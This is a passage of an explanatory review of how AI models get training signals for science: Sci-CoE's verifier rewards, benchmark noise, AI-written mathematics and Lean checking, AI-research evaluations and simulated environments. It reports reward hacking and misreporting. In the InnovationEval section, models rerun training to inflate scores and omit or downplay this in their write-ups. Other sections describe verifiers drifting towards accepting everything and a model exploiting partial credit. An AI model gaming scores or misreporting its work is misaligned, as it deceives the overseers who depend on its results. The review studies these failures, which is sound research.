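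| Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | $J$ | Sci-CoE's reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The strategy in the last row is the worst possible because it gets every verdict wrong. Sci-CoE's formula, as printed, gives it 0, the same as a strategy that accepts everything, while a strategy that makes one mistake in eight gets −1. Like Sci-CoE's formula, CURE's rule heavily penalizes rejecting a single right answer, but it also penalizes accepting wrong answers, so the worst strategy receives the largest penalty.

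A model judge will inevitably make occasional mistakes, and these make the fault more serious. A strategy that accepts each right solution with a probability of 90% and rejects 80% of the wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7. If a question has eight right solutions and the mistakes are independent, the strategy accepts all eight only 43% of the time. Its average reward is then $0.8 \times (0.43 - 0.57)$, or about −0.11. Accepting everything gets a reward of 0, so if the training used the printed formula, it favoured this useless strategy over the good one. Under CURE's rule, the good strategy would average about +0.23.

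This can lead to verifier collapse, in which a trained verifier drifts towards checks that pass nearly everything. The researchers note that a strategy loses reward if it rejects even one correct solution, which favours superficial checks. Once every solution passes every strategy, the solver learns nothing from the verdicts. When the researchers trained the second stage on consistency alone, the strategies formed a few tight clusters, and many were simple checks of an answer's format. Consistency scores were high because such checks agree with each other.

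*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a more severe collapse in a system that used the same weights to write answers and judge them. The task was following instructions, such as limits on length, rather than science. The verifier came to accept almost every answer, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps. When the same weights do both jobs, training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient. Sci-CoE's fixed judge partly prevents the second because training cannot change how the judge interprets a strategy, but the model can still write strategies that require very little.

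### Closeness is not truth

Sci-CoE uses its reliability and diversity scores to guard against collapse. The reliability score rewards strategies close to the average, because an unusual strategy may be off topic or make no sense. This is a reasonable way to filter out nonsense, but closeness to the average isn't evidence that a check is correct. If most of the strategies share a misconception, the average reflects it too. In the distillation example, with 13 broad checks and three careful ones, the careful checks would probably be furthest from the average, and the furthest strategy always gets a reliability score of zero.

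The diversity score should compensate, but neither formula measures how different the strategies are overall. Suppose training moved every point nine tenths of the way towards the centre, turning 16 distinct checks into 16 paraphrases of one. Every distance would shrink in the same proportion and every direction would stay the same, so neither score would change. The diversity score also doesn't detect clustering. Each strategy scores 16/15 whether the 16 are spread evenly around a circle or split into two groups of eight identical strategies on opposite sides.

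In the paper's plots, the strategies spread out more evenly when training includes these two scores. But the plots use the same distances and directions that the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence that the strategies became better at catching errors. A more direct test would measure the share of wrong solutions that pass the strategies' checks. The nearest evidence comes from three benchmarks in which a model judges given answers. Qwen3-8B's gains on them were small for a method that trains the model to check: from 75.2% to 76.1% on VerifyBench-Hard, from 82.4% to 83.4% on SCI-VerifyBench and from 83.9% to 84.5% on RM-Bench.

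### Results by model

The main tests are GPQA-Diamond, 198 of the hardest GPQA questions; MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination in 14 subjects; and UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate physics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent before training and after both stages.

| Model | Unlabelled questions | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 30.81 → 35.35 | 57.39 → 58.51 | 20.67 → 22.64 |
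| Qwen3-8B | 30,000 | 61.62 → 65.66 | 63.19 → 64.34 | 31.76 → 33.10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30,000 | 71.21 → 74.75 | 78.25 → 79.80 | 43.57 → 43.70 |
| Agents-A1-4B | 30,000 | – | 77.28 → 78.72 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18,000 | 81.31 → 79.29 | 81.06 → 81.34 | 45.07 → 45.96 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18,000 | 52.02 → 55.05 | 62.92 → 63.40 | 18.91 → 19.35 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18,000 | 35.35 → 36.36 | 40.91 → 40.72 | 7.59 → 7.90 |

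Most scores rose, and most changes were small. Choosing a newer model made a bigger difference than the training did. Qwen3.5-4B has half the parameters of Qwen3-8B but scored almost ten points higher on GPQA-Diamond before training. Even before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly above the 79.3% average that *VeRA* (2026) reports for 16 leading models.

The researchers suggest that the largest model gained little because they had chosen the training questions for weaker models. The two smallest models often fell into repetitive loops and reached the token limit before giving an answer, so some of the change in their scores may come from learning to finish rather than from getting better at science.

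Gains also varied within the tests. On UGPhysics, Qwen3-8B improved by almost five points in electromagnetism but fell by 0.2 points in mechanics and thermodynamics. The 235-billion-parameter judge used in training also graded this test, so the scoring could favour answers written in a way that the judge tends to accept.

### Eight questions

The paper highlights Qwen3-8B's four-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, from 122 correct answers to 130. Five of the eight additional correct answers were in biology, two in chemistry and one in physics. The test has only 19 biology questions.

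A score on 198 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on many more questions of the same kind. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.616 \times 0.384}{198}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. Comparing two models involves two uncertain scores, which would normally make the error larger, but both models answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that these effects roughly cancel. The standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score.

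By this rule, the gain is about 1.2 standard errors. If the training had no effect, a change at least this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. The two-point fall for Qwen3.5-9B is a difference of four questions, so it could easily be due to chance too.

The rule is only an average, and whether a gain could be luck depends on how many individual answers changed. If training corrected 27 answers and spoiled 19, the net gain of eight could easily be luck. Correcting ten and spoiling two would give the same net gain, but a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The paper gives only totals, which fit both cases.

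Repeated runs would also help. Every GPQA-Diamond score in the paper corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, as one would expect from a single run. Chen, Lin and colleagues instead averaged ten attempts at each question. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs in mathematics, with the largest on tests of only 30 or 40 questions. GPQA-Diamond has more questions, but a four-point gain is still hard to establish with one run.

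The smaller gains on the larger tests are better evidence. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.4 points, and Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.15 points is more than twice that. UGPhysics has about 5,500 problems in English, and the gain of 1.34 points is about two standard errors. The results across models are also some evidence. With 18,000 unlabelled questions, five of the six models tested on GPQA-Diamond improved, and the average gain was 1.6 points. Sci-CoE therefore probably has a real effect of a point or two. These calculations cover only the noise in testing. A second training run from the same starting model might come out differently, and no outside group appears to have published a replication since *Sci-CoE* first appeared in February 2026.

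### Removing the labels or the judge

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the system missing or replaced. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.62 | 63.19 | 31.76 |
| No labelled stage, consistency reward only | 58.08 | 63.00 | 31.61 |
| 400 labelled questions, no reliability or diversity reward | 62.12 | 63.36 | 31.79 |
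| 4,000 labelled questions, consistency reward only | 63.13 | 63.27 | 32.07 |
| Large model judges solutions without strategies | 58.08 | 62.98 | 31.25 |
| Trained model applies its own strategies | 59.60 | 63.16 | 31.45 |
| Full system with 18,000 unlabelled questions | 64.14 | 63.53 | 32.46 |

Three versions scored below the untrained model on all three tests. On GPQA-Diamond they answered four to seven fewer questions correctly, which is within the noise, and on MMLU-Pro they scored at most 0.2 points lower. The safest conclusion is that these versions brought no improvement, though it is less clear whether they did harm.

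The version without labels also lacks the rewards for reliability and diversity, so it is fairer to compare it with the version that had 4,000 labelled questions and the same consistency reward. That version got ten more questions right on GPQA-Diamond, and the two versions differed by 0.3 and 0.5 points on the other tests. This fits the findings in code, where ten labelled problems brought ZeroCoder's results close to those from training with known answers.

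Adding the two geometric rewards raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 1.0 points, or two questions, and the other scores by 0.3 and 0.4 points. The small effect isn't surprising given the faults in the formulas.

The large judge's failure without strategies is the most interesting result in the table, if it holds up. It suggests that Sci-CoE does more than copy a better model's opinions, which did not help on their own. A strategy replaces the vague question of whether a solution is right with a narrower one. Using several strategies also gives each solution a graded score instead of the pass or fail of a direct verdict. The researchers also argue, based on a difference of three right answers (118 against 115), that an eight-billion-parameter model with strategies judges better than a 235-billion-parameter model without them.

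The only version that was self-play in the strict sense, in which the model applied its own strategies, produced no gain on any test. Sci-CoE's improvement therefore depended on a judge about 29 times the size of the model being trained. The judge has scientific knowledge that the smaller model lacks and can use it in any check, as it did with the distillation column.

The unlabelled questions came largely from collections that include reference answers, which the researchers withheld. Sci-CoE does not report a comparison run trained on the same 30,000 questions with their answers. Such a run would have shown how much of the possible improvement the method captures, as Qi and colleagues' oracle runs did for knights and knaves puzzles.

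### Other ways to judge science answers

J-Zero, in which Chu and colleagues train the judge alongside the solver, had larger gains than Sci-CoE on the same kind of examination, without a training set of science questions. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.0% to 63.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 30.5% to 33.2% on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. R-Zero, which relies on votes, reached 60.9% and 31.9%. Part of J-Zero's advantage over Sci-CoE may come from better formatting, since J-Zero began with base models.

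Its judge began as an existing reward model with eight billion parameters, already trained on preference data. Chu and colleagues trained it further on pairs of answers, presuming that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks was better than one written in one go. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, agreed with only 21% of these labels, so the judge at first learned from mostly wrong ones. Labels for the other kind of pair, which compared the solver's answer with the proposer's, were right 88% of the time in that round. Agreement on the first kind passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. With a frozen judge, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7% on tests with checkable answers, compared with 54.4% for the full system.

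*Dual Consensus* (2026) raises a doubt about all these results. It trained models only on mathematics problems, without answers, using a more elaborate form of voting, yet their MMLU-Pro scores rose by 7.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 4.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 6.1 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Many science questions need careful calculation, and any training that makes a model reason more steadily can help with them. A higher score on a science examination therefore does not prove that a model has learned to check science. Mathematics made up more than a fifth of Sci-CoE's larger training set, and a run on mathematics alone would have shown how much the science questions added.

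A physics simulator can also replace the judge, as in *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The model proposes a scene of moving objects, and the simulator works out what happens and writes a multiple-choice question about it. An earlier version gave partial credit for numerical answers that came close. The reward rose during training while exact correctness stayed near zero, because the model could earn credit for safe guesses such as a middling value. A model can thus exploit the scoring rule even when the answers it is checked against are sound. Hu and colleagues therefore switched to questions with exactly one right option.

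### Known answers and open questions

Examination questions are useful for this research because their answers are known. Researchers can withhold the answer key during training, then use it to test whether agreement among the checks indicated correct answers. They can also compare methods within hours. The drawback is that examinations favour the kind of question that is easiest to check.

GPQA-Diamond shows how strong that selection can be. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its construction. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with more than half an hour per question and full use of the web. The Diamond subset keeps only the questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Experts therefore agree on the answers to these hard questions, whereas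 research questions are often open because experts disagree or don't know the answer.

Having four options to choose from also raises a model's score. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with reference answers and marking criteria, and it scored 63.2% on GPQA-Diamond. When they removed the options and had GPT-4o reword the questions to work without them, the score fell to 32.4%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, a score of 63.2% would mean it knew about 51%. The remaining loss of almost 19 points is probably because the model could no longer rule out poor options or work backwards from the choices given, though the rewording and the marking of free answers may have made the new test harder in other ways.

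Sci-CoE's gains are therefore evidence that a model became slightly better at reaching answers scientists already have. The tests don't measure whether its strategies could separate a true new hypothesis from a false one, because no question requires it. Measuring that would also take time. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) notes that checking a research outcome can be slow or difficult when it needs laboratory work or proprietary data. In the distillation example, a stage-by-stage calculation is enough to check the answer because the mixture's properties are known. If nobody had measured them, an engineer would have to do that first.

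## Research systems in use: why mathematical claims settle faster than scientific ones

An open question has no answer key, so anyone who claims to have answered it must convince people some other way. In 2026, AI systems made hundreds of such claims in mathematics, and computers or experts could settle many of them quickly. Claims about biology, and even about AI, usually take much longer to settle.

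### Open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made at least partial progress on roughly 9%. The manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

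On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In mid-2025 the headline news had still been that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

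None of this reveals how the companies trained their models. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its proofs, with short summaries of the model's attempts. These show how the model worked on the problems, not how it was trained, so the results are not evidence for or against solver-verifier self-play. But they show how quickly people can settle a claim whose answer nobody knew beforehand.

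### How a mathematical claim settles

The first corrections came within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

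An error can spread further when papers depend on one another. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof takes 62 pages and uses two other new results from the same release, so a reader who wants to be sure must check three papers.

Lean shortens this work considerably. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language. The three withdrawn papers had none. One paper with code takes 199 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a result that the full proof superseded six weeks later. Someone who trusts Lean can skip those pages and read only the nine-line formal statement, which uses the standard definition of the zeta function from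 Lean's public library.

Someone still has to read the formal statements, though. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. Xena later found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena gives the example of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The paper proves the conjecture in full, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main result, but anyone who assumed that a paper with code had a checked main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

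Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and wrote in November that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Caution is needed because a model may exploit whatever the checker lets through, and because Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false statement. Both problems are manageable, since anyone can download the code and repeat the check, and a repaired version of Lean can recheck every old proof. Most of the papers have no code, so they still need expert readers.

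### Findings confirmed in a laboratory

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a 2026 review by Zitnik and four co-authors, reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several "AI scientists", systems that propose hypotheses, suggest experiments and analyse data. A confirmed finding shows that such a system can be right, but not how often. Working out a success rate would also require counting the suggestions that failed and those that no laboratory tried. OpenAI's release, by contrast, came with a count of this kind, 372 out of about 4,000.

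Zitnik and her co-authors describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". In mathematics and program search, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and score each one with negligible effort, often immediately. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result usually makes a hypothesis more or less likely without settling it. A system that learns from such tests therefore gets sparse, late and noisy feedback.

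### One hypothesis from proposal to result

A real case similar to Wei's example of a new diet shows why scientific claims can take years to settle. By 1981, studies had found less lung cancer among people who ate plenty of fruit and vegetables containing beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. Epidemiologists proposed that beta-carotene itself might be protecting them. Researchers in Finland then gave supplements or a placebo to 29,133 male smokers for five to eight years. In 1994 they reported that men who took beta-carotene had developed 18% more lung cancer than men who did not.

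Wei's five conditions for easy checking fit this hypothesis badly:

1. **Agreement on a good answer.** Doctors largely agree on who has lung cancer. They could still disagree about what the trial had refuted, because beta-carotene might work in vegetables but not in pills, or might come too late for men who had smoked for decades.
2. **Speed.** Wei asks for a few seconds, and this verdict took 13 years.
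3. **Many checks at once.** The trial tested beta-carotene and vitamin E together. Testing a thousand supplements in the same way, two to a trial, would take nearly 15 million volunteers.
4. **Low noise.** Only 876 of the men developed lung cancer, so the 18% has a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 36%. A trial a quarter of the size could easily have missed the effect.
5. **Ranking.** With intervals this wide, a trial can hardly separate a supplement that raises the risk by 10% from one that raises it by 25%.

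The observations that prompted the trial were sound. People who ate more of these vegetables really did get less lung cancer. But several theories fit that fact. Beta-carotene might protect the lungs, or some other substance in vegetables might, or people who eat vegetables might smoke less. Bayes' rule shows why collecting more of the same data doesn't help. For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and data $D$,

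$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds between them do not change. To tell them apart, researchers need an experiment for which the two hypotheses predict different results, such as giving people the pigment without the vegetables.

A language model trained on the literature of 1985 would have had the same observations and the experts' opinions about them. Most of its sampled answers would probably have given the promising explanation, and a majority vote would have made it the pseudo-label.

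When a prediction fails, it can also be hard to tell what was wrong, because no hypothesis predicts a result alone. The forecast of fewer cancers also depended on what philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions, here that a pill acts like food, that the dose was suitable and that the men took their pills. The trial showed that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which. An American trial in smokers and asbestos workers, which ended early in 1996 after finding a similar excess of cancers, made it much harder to blame something peculiar to Finland. A Lean proof also has auxiliary assumptions, in its axioms and definitions, but they are all written down, so a reader can inspect them without running another trial.

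### Counting verdicts

Most laboratory tests are much quicker than a trial. A rough calculation with invented but plausible figures shows how much slower even a fast test is than a program.

Suppose one processor tests a program in a tenth of a second, so it can run 864,000 tests a day. Now suppose a laboratory tests whether compounds protect cells from damage, using plastic plates with 96 small wells. It keeps six wells on each plate for controls and tries each compound in three wells to reduce noise, so each plate tests 30 compounds. If the laboratory runs ten plates at a time and the cells take four days to respond, it tests 300 compounds every four days, or 75 a day.

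Let one training step use 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, and let every answer need one verdict, for a total of 512.

| | Interpreter, one processor | Laboratory, ten plates |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per day | 864,000 | 75 |
| Time for one training step | 51 seconds | 6.8 days |
| Time for 1,000 training steps | 14 hours | 19 years |

More plates would shorten each step, but not below the four days the cells need. Even if the laboratory could test all 512 compounds at once, 1,000 steps in sequence would take 11 years. A training loop could avoid some of this waiting by proposing new compounds before the old results arrive, but it would then be choosing them without the latest results.

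Noise makes laboratory results less useful as well as scarcer. Suppose that 1% of the proposed compounds protect the cells, and that the test passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The test is good by the measure used for training ($J = 0.75$), but out of 1,000 compounds, about 8 good ones and 50 useless ones would pass, so only 14% of the apparent successes would be real. Repeating the test on everything that passed would raise this to 72% if the errors were independent, but they often aren't. For example, if the test measures glowing cells, a compound that glows by itself will pass every time.

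### Scientific questions that have quick checks

Some scientific questions are about as easy to check as a program. These examples run roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Question | What settles it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| How many plates does a distillation column need for a mixture with known properties? | A calculation | Seconds |
| Does a certain pattern appear in genomes that laboratories have already sequenced? | A search of existing data | Minutes to hours |
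| Does a change to the training method make a small neural network learn faster? | A training run | Hours |
| Does a compound block a certain enzyme in a test tube? | A laboratory assay | Days |
| Does a supplement prevent lung cancer? | A clinical trial | Years |
| What caused a particular mass extinction? | Whatever evidence the rocks have kept | No fixed time |

A computer can answer the first three questions without any new physical measurement, so a training loop could use them much as it uses an interpreter. Physics, chemistry and the part of biology that works from existing data have many such questions. The genome search takes minutes only because laboratories have already done years of sequencing.

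The quick check may settle a narrower question than the one scientists care about. Blocking an enzyme in a test tube is a step towards a medicine, but most of the remaining doubt is about what happens in people. Searches of existing data have a different weakness, because a system can try so many patterns that some will fit by luck. If each useless pattern has a 5% chance of looking significant, a system that tries 100 independent ones has a 99% chance of finding at least one that looks significant.

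### AI research: quick experiments, slow judgements

Research on AI is a good test of whether speed is the main obstacle, because its experiments run on computers and produce numerical results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organization Epoch AI that tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper it had not seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

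Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar running times, and counting only the gain that the rules allowed, reduced this to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a technique changes nothing on average, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then score about 1.5 points above the average, which can be mistaken for a real improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol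 left them out. Both write-ups also presented older ideas as if they were new.

Each training run produced its score automatically, but the score measured only how one model performed after one run. It could not establish most of the claim, which was that somebody had found a new technique that works better. To check that claim, the researchers had to read transcripts, identify the reruns, compare running times and trace where the ideas came from.

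Newer models did better but still didn't solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, apparently by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, since its training data probably included the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several poor results. Even a model that had the paper's text fell short of the original score, so a lack of ideas can't fully explain the shortfall. This is a single task based on a single paper, and Owen and Bye call the progress on it exceptionally fast.

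In a second experiment with a more open goal, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

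The agent did all the engineering without help. It proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. It also presented negative results from experiments too small to support them. The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to each question, so some bias is possible, though the scores were not near the borderline. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

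The agent's response to criticism was a weaker part of this process than the checking. The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agent added caveats and carried on with the same approach. In the code experiments, a failed test gave the model something specific to repair. The verdict that "the data are unsuitable" is also correct, but acting on it may mean throwing away several days of work. The agent had abandoned its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

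Ordinary peer review would be a poor replacement for the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many cheap AI-written papers and mention only the successes, which is the rerun problem at the scale of whole papers.

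### True, new and important

Proof checkers can settle whether a mathematical result is true, but even in mathematics, whether it is new or important depends on opinion. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI asked mathematicians to help sort the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, into levels of significance. Counting the papers that mention a problem would be faster, but it would favour problems that are already famous and could not rank a question that nobody has asked before.

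Some of a proof's value also comes later. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in them would find many further uses, some practical. If he is right, the importance of those proofs depends partly on how many people study them, which Lean can't measure on the day of release.

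Models are not yet dependable judges of novelty either. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from the research institute Ai2, reports tests in which small changes to the setup could produce very different verdicts. A training loop that rewarded ideas such a judge rated as novel would have the same problem as loops with other weak model judges, and no answer key exists that could expose it.

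### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think slow human institutions will limit its effects more than its abilities will. In drug development, for example, AI may well speed up discovery while clinical trials still take years. Unlike many people who make this argument, they also ask whether the trials could become faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer models.

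Their evidence for the chasm is the experiment with the two unpublished papers, which all three helped run. The experiment supports a gap between engineering and open-ended research in mid-2026, but it can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take measurements at two different times.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments and interpret their results, a skill that many people regard as a matter of judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks in machine learning. The model under test only described the experiments to run, and a second model, the same for all participants, carried them out. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline. A model that reached the baseline score with half the computation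 had a multiplier of 2.

The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The models' speed in reaching an expert's result is therefore improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

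This is strong evidence that AI can design good experiments, but Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, so their result applies mostly to that kind of work. They also took steps to make the scores trustworthy. Models saw their scores on one set of data, while the final result came from another, hidden set. Other models monitored the exchanges for rule-breaking, and an auditor checked for cheating after each run and found none in the submissions that counted for Opus 5.5. Each task took about 30 hours to build. InnovationEval also used a numerical score, but its results were far worse, perhaps because it required something new as well as a higher score. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't determine the reason from this comparison.

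Freelance work gives more direct evidence about tasks without an automatic check. Human Progress reports results from a benchmark in which people compare an AI's finished project, such as a web application, with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 16.1%, about double the 8.3% for Opus 4.8, though better supporting software accounts for some of the rise. Performance on these human-judged tasks is therefore improving quickly but still low, and the gap between them and verifiable tasks could still be growing if performance on verifiable tasks is improving faster.

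*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A human had to intervene once, when the agent could not find credentials it had stored. This is a weak counterexample because, although building an app involves many open-ended decisions, it is quick to check whether the app is in the store at the end.

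The test based on the two unpublished papers would be stronger if newer models attempted something similar. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, is older than the model that beat the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

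## Attempts to supply science with a training signal: simulations, laboratories and rubrics

Experiments are usually too slow to reward a model thousands of times, so researchers have tried other ways to provide a training signal. They have built tasks in which a program can check the model's answer against a hidden one, connected models to laboratories, and scored answers with model judges or with signals computed from the model itself.

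### Rewarding each step of an analysis

When a model makes ten decisions in analysing a dataset, a single mark for its conclusion doesn't show which decisions were sound. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SciDisco, which rewards the steps separately. Each task has a hypothesis and a real dataset. The model works in turns, writing Python code and reading the output, then submits its findings.

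Each task also has a hidden graph of evidence. Its nodes are steps such as inspecting the data or fitting a statistical model, and its arrows show which steps must come first. A program accepts a turn only if the code and its output complete exactly one new step whose prerequisites are done. If the graph has $N$ steps, each accepted turn earns $1/(N+1)$, and so does a correct submission once all the steps are complete. Every other turn earns nothing.

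One task is to determine from 1,379 weekly influenza records whether the number of cases in one age group helps to predict the total a week later. The graph's ten steps include lining up each week's figures with the previous week's, fitting a model, testing whether its errors still contain a pattern, and checking whether other methods give the same result. Each step is worth 1/11, or about 0.09.

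Training compares eight attempts at the same task, turn by turn. If six of them complete a step on their fourth turn, the average reward for that turn is about 0.07. Those six turns get an advantage of about +0.02, and the other two get −0.07. Ordinary GRPO would give every turn in an attempt the same advantage, including useless turns.

Xu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate 5,620 successful analyses. This raised its success rate on DataSciBench, a set of data-science tasks checked by programs, from 32.4% to 46.8%. Adding ordinary GRPO brought it to 49.5%, while adding the step rewards instead brought it to 56.3%. On DiscoveryBench, where a model judge compares hypotheses drawn from scientific data with known ones, the full training raised the score from 20.0% to 35.2%. On DABStep, which tests analysis of business data, the score rose only from 12.4% to 17.8%, while a smaller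 model built for data analysis scored 38.9%.

The step rewards favour conventional analysis. A statistician who fits a model and runs two diagnostic tests in one block of code would get no reward for that turn, because the program rejects turns that combine steps. An original check that isn't in the graph also gets no reward. Ten experts reviewed the rules behind the graphs, so the required steps are probably sensible, but the expected findings come from a reference analysis of the same dataset. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, completing the steps doesn't show that the model has discovered anything new.

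### Screening out lucky guesses

A model can also reach the right answer without reasoning from evidence. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes 27 families of simulated problems designed to make this difficult. In each, the model chooses experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer, which a program compares with a hidden truth. The subjects include faulty circuits, chemical reactions and causal networks.

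Before accepting a difficulty level, Lorup runs several scripts on 64 examples at that level. A script that reasons from all the evidence must succeed on at least 75%. The best script that doesn't reason this way may succeed on at most 25%, and scripts that use particular shortcuts on at most 35%.

In the easiest level of one family, for example, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the model can run five tests, each on any group of samples. Halving the group each time always finds the contaminated sample, because $2^5 = 32$. Testing five samples one at a time, then guessing if all are clean, succeeds only 6 times in 32, or 19%. With only eight samples, this method would succeed 75% of the time, and the level would be useless for teaching a model to plan experiments.

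The screening worked less well once training began. Lorup trained a nine-billion-parameter model on its own successful attempts, adding some from stronger models in later rounds. The model's success rate on the 12 main families used in training rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it learned to write its actions in the required format. The rate rose from 8.3% to 16.7% on three related families kept out of training, but stayed at zero on one of them.

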